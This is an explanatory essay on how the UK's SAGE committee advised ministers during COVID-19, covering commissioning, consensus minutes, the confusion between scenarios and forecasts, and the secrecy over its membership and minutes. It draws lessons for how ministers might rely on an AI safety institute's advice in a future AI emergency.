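# "Following the science": COVID-19 advisory committees as a precedent for AI governance

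## Scientific advice in a British emergency, and the question it raises for AI

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a committee of experts that the UK government convenes in a crisis to give it a single source of scientific advice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists' advice reached ministers mainly through SAGE, and ministers told the public that they were "following the science". Critics said the ministers were using scientists as a shield, and David King, a former chief scientific adviser, convened a rival group called Independent SAGE to give advice in public. Governments have since set up expert bodies for artificial intelligence, and ministers could rely on them in the same way in an emergency.

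Much of the British public saw this arrangement on television in the spring of 2020, when the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced the latest measures at Downing Street press conferences. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, often joined him to explain the evidence. The pair became the public face of the scientific community, according to *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, a comparison of four European countries. On 12 March, in the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), Johnson told viewers that "at all stages, we have been guided by the science". He said he was keeping schools open because the scientific advice was that closing them could do more harm than good, and he left Vallance to explain why whole households did not yet have to isolate. Four days later he announced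 much stricter measures. In that day's *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020), he cited SAGE by name and described everything the government did as "based scrupulously on the best scientific advice".

Viewers had no way to check this. The government published neither the names of the people on the committee nor its minutes until May.

### The committee and the people around it

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) is the fullest account of how the system worked. It is the report on government decision-making by the statutory UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which Baroness Hallett chairs. In her account, as in the official rules, ministers make the decisions. Early in a serious emergency they do so in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Prime Minister or a senior secretary of state chairs it, according to *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer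 by the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

Under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), updated after the pandemic, a single department leads on most emergencies that need central government. The Prime Minister's Office activates COBR for the most severe or complex ones. Only COBR can activate SAGE, except that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser may call a "precautionary" SAGE meeting when a risk is growing and COBR has not yet met.

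SAGE's work on COVID-19 began with a precautionary meeting that Vallance called for 22 January 2020, two days before COBR first met on the virus, according to the dates in *COVID-19 and science advice on the ‘Grand Stage’*. *Science and policy in extremis* quotes the minutes of that meeting, which record that SAGE could not yet tell whether it would have to meet again. It had met 21 times by the end of March.

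Two officials connect the committee to ministers. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and holds the rank of permanent secretary, the same as the civil servants who run departments. Vallance, a clinical academic with a background in medicine and pharmacology, held the post from April 2018 to March 2023 and chaired every SAGE meeting on COVID-19. The Chief Medical Officer is the government's principal medical adviser and co-chairs SAGE in health emergencies. Whitty, an epidemiologist and infectious disease physician, had taken that post only in October 2019. The two men spoke several times a day, and both told the Inquiry that their advice matched the vast majority of the time.

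According to Hallett, all contact between SAGE and the decision-makers went through these two. Officials from government departments could observe meetings, and the minutes circulated across government. But a minister who spoke of "the science" was relying largely on what two people had told him about the views of a much bigger group.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser all year round. In an emergency, its civil servants also act as SAGE's secretariat, preparing papers for the scientists to review, writing the minutes and turning the advice into briefs for ministers. The government also has a permanent advisory network that has little to do with emergencies. According to *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies*, almost every department has its own chief scientific adviser, usually a senior academic on secondment. The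 Institute for Government counts over 70 standing advisory committees and councils.

Unlike those standing committees, SAGE exists only while an emergency lasts, and the government assembles it afresh each time. Ministers first used it in 2009, for swine flu, and later for the volcanic ash that disrupted flights in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and the Salisbury poisonings in 2018. The Institute for Government gives at least ten activations before COVID-19, while *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* gives nine since 2009. Before 2009, chief scientific advisers improvised. In 2001, David King, the chief scientific adviser who went on to found Independent SAGE in 2020, created a science group solely for the foot-and-mouth epidemic among farm animals.

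SAGE has no standing members, so someone has to choose who attends. In January 2020 Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list with the secretariat, including people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. The list then changed as new questions arose. Choosing participants this way lets SAGE match its expertise to the emergency, but it also gave two officials considerable influence over which scientists the government heard from. Vallance acknowledged to the Inquiry that the system tended to favour experts who were already known.

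SAGE advises on scientific and technical matters but does not make policy or carry it out. As Vallance put it, "science advisers advise and ministers decide". Economics is outside SAGE's remit. The Treasury handles economic advice in an emergency, and Hallett found that the government set up no economic counterpart to SAGE during the pandemic. So even a government that did everything SAGE recommended would have had to judge for itself whether the harm to jobs and businesses was justified.

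### Sub-groups and scale

Specialist groups that reported to SAGE did much of the detailed work. The most influential was the modelling group, SPI-M-O, which is the emergency arm of a standing committee at the Department of Health and Social Care. It estimated how fast the virus was spreading, how many people might need a hospital bed, and how closing schools or imposing a lockdown might change those numbers. It first discussed COVID-19 on 27 January 2020, met at least weekly for the rest of that year and grew to about 50 modellers.

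The government convened a separate group for behavioural scientists, SPI-B, in February 2020. Its psychologists and other social scientists worked mainly on how to help people keep to the rules. The group's predecessor in the swine flu pandemic had covered "behaviour and communication", but the government dropped "communication" in 2020 because it considered communications its own operational business. Hallett thinks this rested on a misunderstanding, because the research behind a public message is a scientific matter even if the message itself is the government's.

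A third body, NERVTAG, which advises the health department on new respiratory viruses, stayed formally separate from SAGE but took commissions from it. NERVTAG met on 13 January, before the others, and judged the risk to the British population "very low".

SAGE was not designed for an emergency this long. Its earlier activations had dealt with short, self-contained events. Between January 2020 and February 2022 it met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work, usually without pay. Lawrence Freedman's *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19* (2020) puts attendance at ten to twenty people in the early meetings and over fifty by mid-May 2020, when everyone was joining by video.

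The route from SAGE to ministers also changed. SAGE was meant to report to COBR, but in mid-March the government set up a new layer of ministerial groups. Vallance told the Inquiry that for the next two months scientists' advice went straight into regular meetings at 10 Downing Street, while it was less clear how it reached the new groups. In May the government replaced these groups with two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and a COVID-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. The period of greatest confusion therefore overlapped almost exactly with the first lockdown, when ministers were citing the science most insistently at their press conferences.

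### Four decisions

The table compares what ministers said about the science with what they did on four dates in 2020. Its right-hand column follows the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

| Date | What the UK government did | What the Inquiry later concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 March | Advised people to stop non-essential contact and travel, and households with symptoms to isolate | Earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary |
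| 23 March | Announced the first lockdown | The lockdown was justified but should have come a week earlier |
| 4 July | Lifted most restrictions in England | The government went ahead despite advice that this was high-risk |
| 5 November | Began a second lockdown in England | A short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened it or possibly avoided it |

The measures of 16 March were advice. Compulsory measures followed on 23 March, although the regulations behind them did not take effect until 26 March. Both sets of measures applied across the UK, but health is a devolved matter, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland left the first lockdown on their own timetables. The two later dates therefore apply only to England.

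The Inquiry's best-known finding is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England in the first wave, up to 1 July, if the March lockdown had begun a week earlier. The figure comes from modelling events that did not happen, so it is better read as a rough estimate than as a count.

The four dates are useful because ministers' decisions did not always match the scientific advice. After reading the first batch of SAGE minutes when the government released them, Freedman concluded that ministers had followed their scientific advisers on the timing of the March lockdown, and that the advisers were not then pressing for an earlier one. In July ministers went ahead against a warning, and in the autumn they waited six weeks after first being advised to impose restrictions before announcing a lockdown. Whether the government "followed the science" in 2020 therefore depends on the decision,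 and March is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

### The question for AI

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain set up its own in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Like SAGE, it gives technical advice to people with the power to act on it, but it is a permanent organisation with its own staff, who are at work before any emergency begins.

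The UK Government's rules on SAGE cover emergencies of every kind, so a serious enough AI incident could activate both COBR and SAGE. Under those rules, an existing government agency or advisory group with the right expertise can become SAGE during the emergency, join it as a sub-group, or stay outside and keep in regular contact. AISI could plausibly take any of these roles. The government structures above it would also resemble those planned for another pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) sets out those plans, in which COBR manages the first phase and a taskforce may take over for a longer one, with SAGE supplying scientific advice.

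If an AI system caused or threatened serious harm, would ministers present their choices as dictated by such a body?

Suppose AISI's tests showed a widely used model helping people attack hospital computer systems, and a minister had to decide whether to seek its withdrawal. The tests could establish how capable the model was and perhaps how likely further attacks were, but not whether preventing those attacks was worth disrupting every business that relied on the model. A minister who announced that the institute's findings left no choice would be sheltering behind advice, which means presenting a political decision as dictated by experts so that they take the blame.

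Deference to advice is a different failing, in which a minister in effect lets the experts make the decision, whether or not anyone blames them afterwards. Freedman touches on both failings. He observes that following experts gives a government "some cover when things go wrong", but he worries mainly about advice that ministers never question because they find it convenient. He compares this with the run-up to the Iraq War, when ministers accepted flawed intelligence about Iraqi weapons and that intelligence suited their policy. Freedman had sat on the official inquiry into the war.

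The two failings can look identical from the outside, because in both the minister publicly appeals to expert advice. To tell them apart, readers need to know what the experts advised, what question the government had asked them, and how much of their disagreement reached the minister.

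## How a minister's question became SAGE's advice

The official process began when COBR sent SAGE a commission, a formal request to answer a stated question. Specialist sub-groups then reviewed the evidence or ran models. SAGE discussed their conclusions, usually just before COBR met, and Vallance presented the result to ministers. According to the UK Government's explainer *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), ministers received the advice with a description of its uncertainties. In practice, information could be lost at every stage, and some was lost before the scientists had started work.

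### The question

A good commission is a question that evidence can answer. *Science advice in a crisis*, an Institute for Government study (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020), reports an example that an experienced SAGE member gave from the Salisbury poisonings: how toxic is the nerve agent Novichok? COBR's civil servants were supposed to work with ministers and departments on a question until evidence could answer it.

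The answer to "Should we close the schools?" depends on which pupils would stay at home, for how long, and whether the government cares more about hospital beds or children's education. SAGE struggled to give useful advice on school closures, which were announced on 18 March 2020, because it did not know what ministers wanted to prioritise or which options they would consider.

Hallett heard that some questions were too detailed and others too vague. Vallance told her that the government often asked for finer detail than the evidence could support, which left the modelling group, SPI-M-O, with a flood of requests to model very specific policies. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, SPI-B, found some of its early commissions vague. Scientists often had to clarify or rewrite a question before they could start, which delayed the advice. Departments also approached sub-groups directly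 instead of using the official channel, sometimes with deadlines that the scientists thought nearly impossible.

Other questions reached SAGE late or not at all. John Edmunds, an infectious disease modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and a SAGE member, said that the government had not consulted SAGE about Eat Out to Help Out, the Treasury scheme that subsidised restaurant meals in the summer of 2020. The return of students to universities was foreseeable from March, but the government asked SAGE about it almost too late to affect policy. The sub-groups were free to set their own questions, and some advisers began to do so. Much of SPI-M-O's research started with its own members. Advisers who set their own questions still had to judge which work would be useful to ministers.

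Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail. He was not sure that such radical measures were "politically acceptable", so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. The government announced a lockdown on 23 March.

Politics had therefore shaped the science before ministers could follow it. If modellers do not work out what a policy would do, SAGE has little to say about it and does not advise ministers to adopt it. A government that holds back can then truthfully say that it is doing what its scientists advise. Freedman concluded that ministers followed their advisers on the timing of the March lockdown, but the advisers had been guessing what ministers would accept.

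Edmunds was speaking with hindsight, but others have said much the same. Sasse and colleagues report SAGE members saying that scientists delayed recommending the first lockdown because they believed politicians would find it unpalatable. Some interviewees suspected that even Vallance and Whitty censored themselves, though the researchers did not know what the two men had told ministers in private. This evidence does not show how many days were lost. The modellers also knew little about where the virus was because tests were scarce.

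The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) raised a similar worry about how far the scientists had treated the shortage of tests as fixed when they could have tried to change it. SAGE has a better defence on testing, because although it planned contact tracing around the few tests available, Sasse and colleagues found that it consistently told the government to get more.

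Many of the bad questions arose because the government had not said what it wanted. One interviewee described a circular conversation in which ministers asked the scientists what to do and the scientists asked the ministers what they were trying to achieve. Commissioning did improve. In the summer of 2020 the Government Office for Science and the COVID-19 Taskforce began to screen and track requests, and from that December the head of the taskforce attended meetings of SAGE and SPI-M-O. The scientists then had a better idea of which policies were conceivable. This was better than guessing, but it carries the risk that modellers will stop studying whatever an official calls inconceivable.

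Scotland's equivalent of SAGE had some protection against this because it could give advice without being asked. It did so on eight occasions, though its chair estimated that the Scottish Government commissioned about 80% of its advice.

### The sub-groups and the meeting

Once SPI-M-O had a question, it compared results from several university teams, including those at Imperial College London, Warwick and Exeter, so the teams could challenge one another's work. Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol who took part, thought that the Imperial and London School groups dominated and that this made the advice less robust.

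The group then wrote a consensus statement, an agreed summary of what it thought the evidence showed. The statement that SPI-M-O (2021) produced on 7 December, for example, went to SAGE's 98th meeting the same day. SAGE then reached its own consensus, so any disagreement among the modellers had been summarised twice before a minister read the result.

The sub-groups also worked separately. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said it had no links with the behavioural scientists at first. This was a serious gap for school closures, because a model can calculate the effect of fewer contacts in classrooms, but someone has to estimate how often the same children will meet elsewhere. After confusion over the reopening of schools, some SAGE members set up a group that brought modellers and behavioural scientists together, which Sasse and colleagues describe as an exception.

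Vallance told MPs that anyone who pictured SAGE as a "cosy consensus" would be very mistaken. But most of the members who spoke to Sasse and colleagues felt that dissenting voices were not prominent. More than half of SAGE's members were civil servants, who may find it harder than outsiders to ask awkward questions. Vallance himself noted that the minutes rarely recorded the scientists' disagreements.

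### The consensus rule

SAGE's official written output was its minutes. The secretariat drafted them as a consensus statement, and Vallance and Whitty signed them off. The practice came out of the swine flu pandemic. In July 2010 Deirdre Hine, who had reviewed the British response, recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

Whitty told the Inquiry that this did not oblige scientists to agree. SAGE was meant to give a "central view" of scientific understanding at the time and, where necessary, indicate the range of opinion around it. Angela McLean, who became SPI-M-O's other co-chair in March 2020 and later succeeded Vallance, also distinguished a consensus from a compromise.

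Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, objected that the minutes often left out minority views. He thought that giving ministers a single view left them too few options and steered them toward one course of action. Officials who had missed the meeting could also mistake the majority view for a unanimous one.

Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the rule by saying that without it, a prime minister with no scientific training who received a range of opinions would ask Whitty and Vallance which one to listen to. The decision would then rest on one person's view instead of a position that many experts had discussed and tested.

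Hallett supports the consensus rule on balance. Medley estimated that it delayed advice by at most two calendar days, and Hallett thinks the delay was worthwhile. But cases were doubling every three to four days in mid-March 2020, so they grew by roughly 40 to 60 per cent in two days.

Van-Tam has a good argument for giving ministers one conclusion, but it does not justify omitting how confident the experts were in it. Minutes can state the central view and add that several modellers expected a faster spread, and why. The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups said so when they could not agree. SAGE sometimes graded its confidence in its findings. The *SAGE 73 minutes* (2020), from a meeting on 17 December, record high confidence that the evidence was consistent with transmission among schoolchildren when schools were open, but only medium confidence that the half-term holiday had reduced transmission.

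SAGE graded its findings only occasionally, and Whitty told the Inquiry that it should have done so more thoroughly from the start. A committee of MPs had recommended in 2011 that SAGE's minutes record disagreements, but the government had not acted on this by the end of 2020, according to Sasse and colleagues.

The rule also did not stop the Prime Minister from hearing rival opinions outside SAGE's written advice. On 20 September 2020 Johnson held his own meeting with scientists who dissented from the prevailing advice and with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

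### The briefing

Vallance and Whitty's spoken briefings were supposed to supply what the minutes left out. Whitty said they both tried to convey the range of opinion around SAGE's conclusion. This helped the people in the room and anyone who saw a note of the briefing. Officials who had observed the SAGE meeting could also have challenged misleading minutes, but Hallett could not establish whether they generally felt able to.

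Speech also leaves less of a record than writing. The *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023) describes SAGE's minutes and papers as by far the most important documents available for understanding the science advice. A reader can use them to check whether ministers departed from the central view, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a minority of the scientists had argued for what ministers then did.

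The Prime Minister also had to understand the briefings. After a meeting about schools on 4 May 2020, Vallance wrote in his evening notes that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled". In June he recorded that Johnson found it almost impossible to tell relative from absolute risk. (Doubling a one-in-a-million risk is a large relative increase but a tiny absolute one.) In July he noted that Johnson had difficulty with doubling times, the basic measure of how fast an epidemic grows.

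These were private notes, and Vallance told the Inquiry that Johnson's difficulties were not necessarily unique. Helen MacNamara, then the Deputy Cabinet Secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. A former head of a department told Sasse and colleagues that ministers often preferred to hide what they did not know. A minister who cannot follow an argument and does not want to admit it is poorly placed to challenge it, and so can end up deferring to advice without anyone intending it.

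### Forecasts and scenarios

Confusion between two kinds of modelling, forecasts and scenarios, did more public damage. A forecast estimates what will happen, usually in the near future, while a scenario works out what would happen under certain conditions, such as the government closing schools next month or doing nothing.

Suppose a country's hospitals admit 1,000 patients a day with a new disease, and the number doubles every two weeks. A forecast for next week would be about 1,400 a day. In a scenario where the government does nothing for six weeks, admissions would double three times and reach 8,000 a day. A "reasonable worst-case scenario" uses pessimistic but realistic assumptions. For example, if admissions doubled every ten and a half days, they would double four times in the same six weeks and reach 16,000 a day.

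Suppose the government imposes a lockdown after a week and admissions peak at 2,000. Anyone can check the forecast against the number of patients admitted in the first week. The peak of 2,000 does not show that the figures of 8,000 and 16,000 were wrong, because both were for an epidemic in which the government took no action.

Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2020. Modellers prepared draft reasonable worst-case scenarios, and the government used them in its public case for the second lockdown. The lockdown then removed the condition the scenarios depended on. When the worst case did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the SPI-M-O modellers for a failed prediction. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London said this hostility was part of a wider story in which modellers were relentless pessimists.

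Whitty told the Inquiry that the scientists had never presented the scenarios as predictions. Hallett blames ministers' failure to understand the difference. Ministers may instead have understood it and used the figures anyway, because a frightening number helps to defend an unpopular decision. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Either way, the modellers received the criticism for a use of their figures they had not intended.

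Ministers had been warned about this kind of mistake. In July 2009 Liam Donaldson, then the Chief Medical Officer, released scenarios for swine flu that ranged from 3,100 deaths to a reasonable worst case of 65,000. The press widely reported the higher figure. By March 2010 the disease had killed 457 people. Sasse and colleagues criticise Donaldson for not making clear that 65,000 was not the government's main forecast. Hine's review recommended training ministers and officials to interpret such figures.

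However, actual deaths were also far below the best of the 2009 scenarios, so misreading cannot explain everything, and the scenarios themselves can be poor. The online magazine UnHerd (2024) reported on a paper in *Global Epidemiology* that criticised SPI-M's scenarios for two waves in 2021 on these grounds. Before England lifted its restrictions that July, the projections for daily hospital admissions ranged from 100 to 10,000. A range that wide may well contain the right answer, but it is little help in planning how many beds to keep free.

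### The silence afterwards

SAGE's members seldom learned what had become of their advice. Edmunds described Vallance and Whitty as "scrupulous" about not passing on discussions from inside government, which helped protect the scientists from political influence but also kept them uninformed. Rubin said that advice often seemed to vanish into a "black hole", and Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B with him, mostly had to guess which decisions SAGE had affected. Vallance accepted that he and Whitty could have reported back better.

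The same silence helps to explain why scientists modelled lockdowns late. They did not know what ministers were considering, so they had to guess, and in early March they underestimated how far the government would go. Keeping ministers' discussions from SAGE therefore let the scientists' own mistaken political assumptions into its work.

Ministers rarely questioned any scientist other than the two who briefed them. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, set up a separate Scottish advisory group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's experts directly. SPI-M-O eventually built a more direct link to the centre of government. From January 2021, McLean often went to the taskforce's meetings to answer questions about the models, and she arranged for two modellers to work there part-time.

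Hallett would keep the consensus rule but change what the minutes contain. She wants them to give the group's level of confidence, highlight uncertainties more clearly and explain where they come from. She also wants advisers to offer ministers a range of options and leave the choice to them. She thinks officials should tell the advisory groups how their work was used, and that a short course on modelling should be ready for ministers when the next emergency starts.

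She did not make these points formal recommendations. The Cabinet Office focused on the formal ones in its March 2026 response and passed her other findings to policy teams. One formal recommendation would make the planned taskforce responsible for commissioning advice.

The current SAGE rules already cover much of what she wants in the minutes. The UK Government expects SAGE's advice to explain how many experts agree, why the others differ and what causes the uncertainty, and it allows papers that set out options. Those rules date from a year before her report. Much of the wording is probably older still, because the UK Government (2024) described that edition as "not a substantive update", with a full review to follow once the relevant parts of the Inquiry end. SAGE has fallen short of its own definition of consensus before, so written instructions may not be enough.

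Requiring advisers to present several options could make the most difference to how ministers use advice. If SAGE had been required in early March 2020 to estimate the effects of a lockdown alongside those of milder measures, the modellers would have had to study a lockdown whether or not they thought it was politically feasible. Ministers would also have found it harder to present the measures they picked as the only ones the science supported.

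## Secret membership and delayed publication

When ministers began telling the public in March 2020 that they were following scientific advice, nobody outside government could read SAGE's minutes or find an official list of who attended its meetings. The government's website had listed the members of the modelling group, SPI-M, in July 2019, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that the list was gone by 24 March 2020. The behavioural group's members were also secret, while those of NERVTAG, which advised on new viruses, stayed public throughout.

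Hallett heard that most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication of their advice, and that the Cabinet Office made the decision about publishing the minutes.

### From the first papers to the minutes

The government released SAGE's first papers on 20 March, four days after Johnson had said that its measures were based "scrupulously" on scientific advice. The only item listed under modelling of interventions was a report by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. News reports had already credited that team's work with changing the government's course, so the list would have strengthened the impression that "the science" meant a single model. A second batch of papers followed on 30 March.

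The same day, Greg Clark (2020), the MP who chaired the Commons committee, asked for the names of all the experts who had attended SAGE, the dates of its meetings and the membership of its sub-groups. Vallance replied on 4 April in *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups* (2020), giving the dates and the size of each main sub-group but no members' names. The names would be published with the minutes once SAGE had stopped meeting about the emergency. SAGE went on meeting until February 2022, so this plan would have kept the minutes of its first meeting secret for more than two years.

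It lasted less than a month. Clark wrote again on 20 April, and Vallance and Whitty (2020) promised to publish evidence in roughly monthly batches, as authors gave permission. On 24 April the Guardian revealed the names of 23 people who had attended SAGE. Two were political advisers from Downing Street: Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist. Three days later Vallance said he now thought names should come out sooner.

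On 28 April, a minister told the House of Lords (2020) that naming everyone who consented would allow "full transparency on who is contributing". The list published on 4 May did not achieve that. It named 50 people in the main group, but two others asked to stay anonymous, according to Horti's *Government publishes names of scientists in advisory group* (2020). Including the sub-groups, there were 24 requests for anonymity, some possibly from the same people. ITV News' *Partial list of Sage membership released* (2020) noted that the government also left out officials who had attended as observers. David King called the names "a good first step" but not enough, and wanted the advice published too, according to *No 10 facing fresh calls for transparency over Sage pandemic advice*, a news report that INGSA, a network of science advisers, reproduced.

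According to the Government Office for Science's notice *Government publishes SAGE minutes*, the government released the minutes of the first 34 meetings on 29 May, although Hallett's report gives the impression that it released all of them that day. It held back the minutes of meetings after 7 May because ministers were still considering the policies discussed at those meetings.

From then on, the usual wait for publication was about two weeks, with exceptions for live policy and national security. By 30 April 2021 the UK government had released 684 papers and minutes, according to *The Government’s Response to the Science and Technology Committee report* (2021). The wait for minutes still varied widely.

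| SAGE meeting | Minutes published | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January 2020, the first on COVID-19 | 29 May 2020 | 128 days |
| 23 March 2020, the day of the lockdown announcement | 29 May 2020 | 67 days |
| 10 December 2020 | 5 July 2021 | 207 days |
| 17 December 2020 | 15 January 2021 | 29 days |
| 22 December 2020 | 31 December 2020 | 9 days |
| 18 February 2021 | 22 February 2021 | 4 days |

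The longest wait was for *SAGE 72 minutes* (2021). One of its subjects was certification (proof of vaccination or immunity), and the most likely explanation for the delay is that ministers were still deciding whether to require it. *SAGE 73 minutes* contained early signs that a new variant was spreading faster in south-east England, yet the government published it two weeks after *SAGE 74 minutes* (2020), from the following meeting. The four-day release in February 2021 coincided with the government's roadmap out of lockdown, a decision ministers were ready to announce.

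### Cummings and the unnamed officials

Downing Street admitted that Cummings had been to "some meetings" of SAGE but denied that he was a member, according to ITV News' *Dominic Cummings attended meetings of scientific advisory group, No10 admits* (2020). In a letter three weeks earlier, Vallance had listed the kinds of officials who took part but had not mentioned anyone from the Prime Minister's office. King said that scientific advice "should be free of any political bias", according to New Statesman's *Cummings revealed to be on secret coronavirus advisory group* (2020).

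Hallett found that as the response grew, officials from 10 Downing Street, the Treasury and other departments attended as observers, so the presence of Downing Street staff was less unusual than it looked. Observers could ask a question or clarify a point but were not supposed to join the debate. Someone from the Prime Minister's office could have helped the scientists, who often did not know what ministers wanted.

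Scientists who were already guessing at what was politically acceptable had more reason to watch Cummings's reactions than an ordinary note-taker's. The BMJ's news report *Covid-19* (2020) described him as an active participant at several meetings. The minutes are consensus statements, so they don't show how much he said. Vallance told journalists that he could not rule out Cummings sharing his own opinion with Johnson. Cummings may therefore have been a second route from SAGE to the Prime Minister, besides Vallance and Whitty, and the public learned of it from a leak.

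The minutes released in May named Cummings as an observer, but many other officials remained anonymous. Research Professional News found that, in the minutes for 7 May, the UK government had removed the names of one of the 31 experts and four of the seven observers and officials. The Commons committee accepted that junior officials should not be named, but asked for their departments and job titles so that readers could see who in government had heard the advice. The government replied that it already named senior civil servants and special advisers (ministers' political appointees) and would continue to remove junior officials' names. It did not take up the suggestion about job titles.

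### The case for secrecy

The delay was partly a matter of custom. Earlier SAGE minutes had come out only once an emergency was over, as with the Zika outbreak of 2016 and the near collapse of Toddbrook Reservoir in 2019. This delay does little harm when an emergency lasts a few weeks, but it suited the pandemic badly. The rules did not require it. The 2012 SAGE guidance, which was still in force, said that the best time to publish was "often" after the emergency, but that the timing needed thought.

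Vallance also said that the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the government's protective-security agency, had advised keeping members' names secret. Whitty told MPs in April 2020 that the agency had based this advice on SAGE's role in security emergencies, and that the pandemic was not a security emergency. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the advice should not have delayed publication of the names by more than three months.

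Later events made the security argument look better than the committee had allowed. Some members of the public abused and threatened scientists. Whitty told the Inquiry that if naming advisers exposed them or their families to danger, or deterred the best scientists from helping, the harm could outweigh the benefits of transparency. He also thought that publishing the advice itself should be the default. These positions are compatible, because the government can publish minutes with the names removed. (Removing names from a research paper is less effective, since specialists may recognise whose work it is.)

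Still, there are good reasons to name advisers. After the Guardian printed its list, public health specialists could see which kinds of expertise were missing. Vallance answered that at least four people from Public Health England attended every meeting. Allyson Pollock, a public health doctor at Newcastle University, replied that these were mostly microbiologists, who are not trained to control the spread of disease in a community. Whether or not she was right about SAGE, outsiders could hardly have had this argument in March, before the names were public. Asking for consent preserved most of the benefit, because only two people in the main group refused. More might refuse next time, after seeing what happened to those who agreed.

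In his letter to Clark, Vallance also said that secrecy protected advisers from lobbying. He gave no examples, and he added that people were free to reveal that they had attended SAGE, so lobbyists could still have found some of them. *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers* (Thacker, 2020) reports an argument against secrecy from Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American group that campaigns for open government. He told Thacker that companies always know who is advising a government and that secrecy stops only the public from knowing. He was speaking generally and gave no example of lobbying at SAGE.

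Ministers need time to consider advice before the public sees it, but this justifies a delay of only days or weeks. If SAGE's minutes had been published on the evening of each meeting, an option mentioned in them could have become a public demand before anyone had worked out what it would cost, and the scientists might have written blander minutes to avoid this. The UK government defended a protected space for policy-making on similar grounds in 2021. However, ministers managed with a routine delay of about two weeks from the summer of 2020, and Vallance told the Inquiry that the minutes and papers should have been public "from the very beginning".

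The harder problem is who decides when ministers have finished considering a policy. Vallance started the process that led to publication, but he needed the Cabinet Office's approval. The government said in 2021 that the timing of publication in future emergencies would have to be agreed with the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street. Politicians and the officials closest to them therefore control when anyone else can read the minutes and check the politicians' claims against them.

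Some of the delay arose because SAGE's secretariat was overworked and many papers were early drafts that scientists would not normally release before peer review. SAGE later dealt with the problem of drafts by labelling its documents as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Scotland's advisory group published short summaries of its meetings from the outset, although its full minutes began to appear only in November 2020. SAGE could have published similar summaries in February 2020, though summaries can contain too little detail to be useful. Linda Bauld, a professor of public health at the University of Edinburgh, told Thacker that even the Scottish group's minutes contained little information.

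### Financial interests

Scientists on SAGE had to declare their financial interests to the government, but for most of 2020 the public could not see these declarations. When Thacker, a journalist writing for the BMJ, asked for them, the Government Office for Science sent a blank copy of the form and declined to release the completed ones. In 2011, a committee of MPs had called for such declarations to be published.

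Vallance's interests had already caused a row. He had headed research and development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 60 million doses of a vaccine that the company was still developing, and in September the press reported that he held about £600,000 of the company's shares. They were a deferred bonus, according to Research Professional News. The government said that ministers decided on vaccine contracts without input from Vallance.

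Thacker's other main case concerned John Bell of Oxford University, who advised the government on vaccines and chaired its testing panel. Bell held £773,000 of shares in Roche, which sold the government £13.5 million of antibody tests in May 2020. He said he had no role in the purchase and had disclosed his interests to the government. The bodies involved were separate from SAGE.

These cases show that the public had to rely on newspapers to find out about the scientists' shareholdings. They are not evidence that the shareholdings changed anyone's advice, or that the scientists hid them from the government. The government then published the *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants’ interests*, which covers personal and business interests relevant to the meetings each person attended. The government's online list of participants, *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), linked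 to the register from 8 January 2021, a month after Thacker's article and almost a year after SAGE's first meeting on the virus.

### Checking a claim to follow advice

To check whether a government is following scientific advice, outsiders have to compare the advice with the decision. In March 2020 the public could see the decision but not the advice. A minister could have followed SAGE closely, taken only the convenient parts of its advice or ignored it, and still said the same thing at the press conference. Anyone who wanted to compare Johnson's claim about schools on 12 March with SAGE's minutes had to wait 11 weeks.

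Until the minutes came out, ministers could not prove that the timing of the March lockdown matched their advisers' views, and the scientists could not point to what SAGE had advised. According to the BMJ's *Covid-19*, some scientists feared that ministers would use them as "human shields" at a future public inquiry. King convened Independent SAGE that May largely in response to the secrecy.

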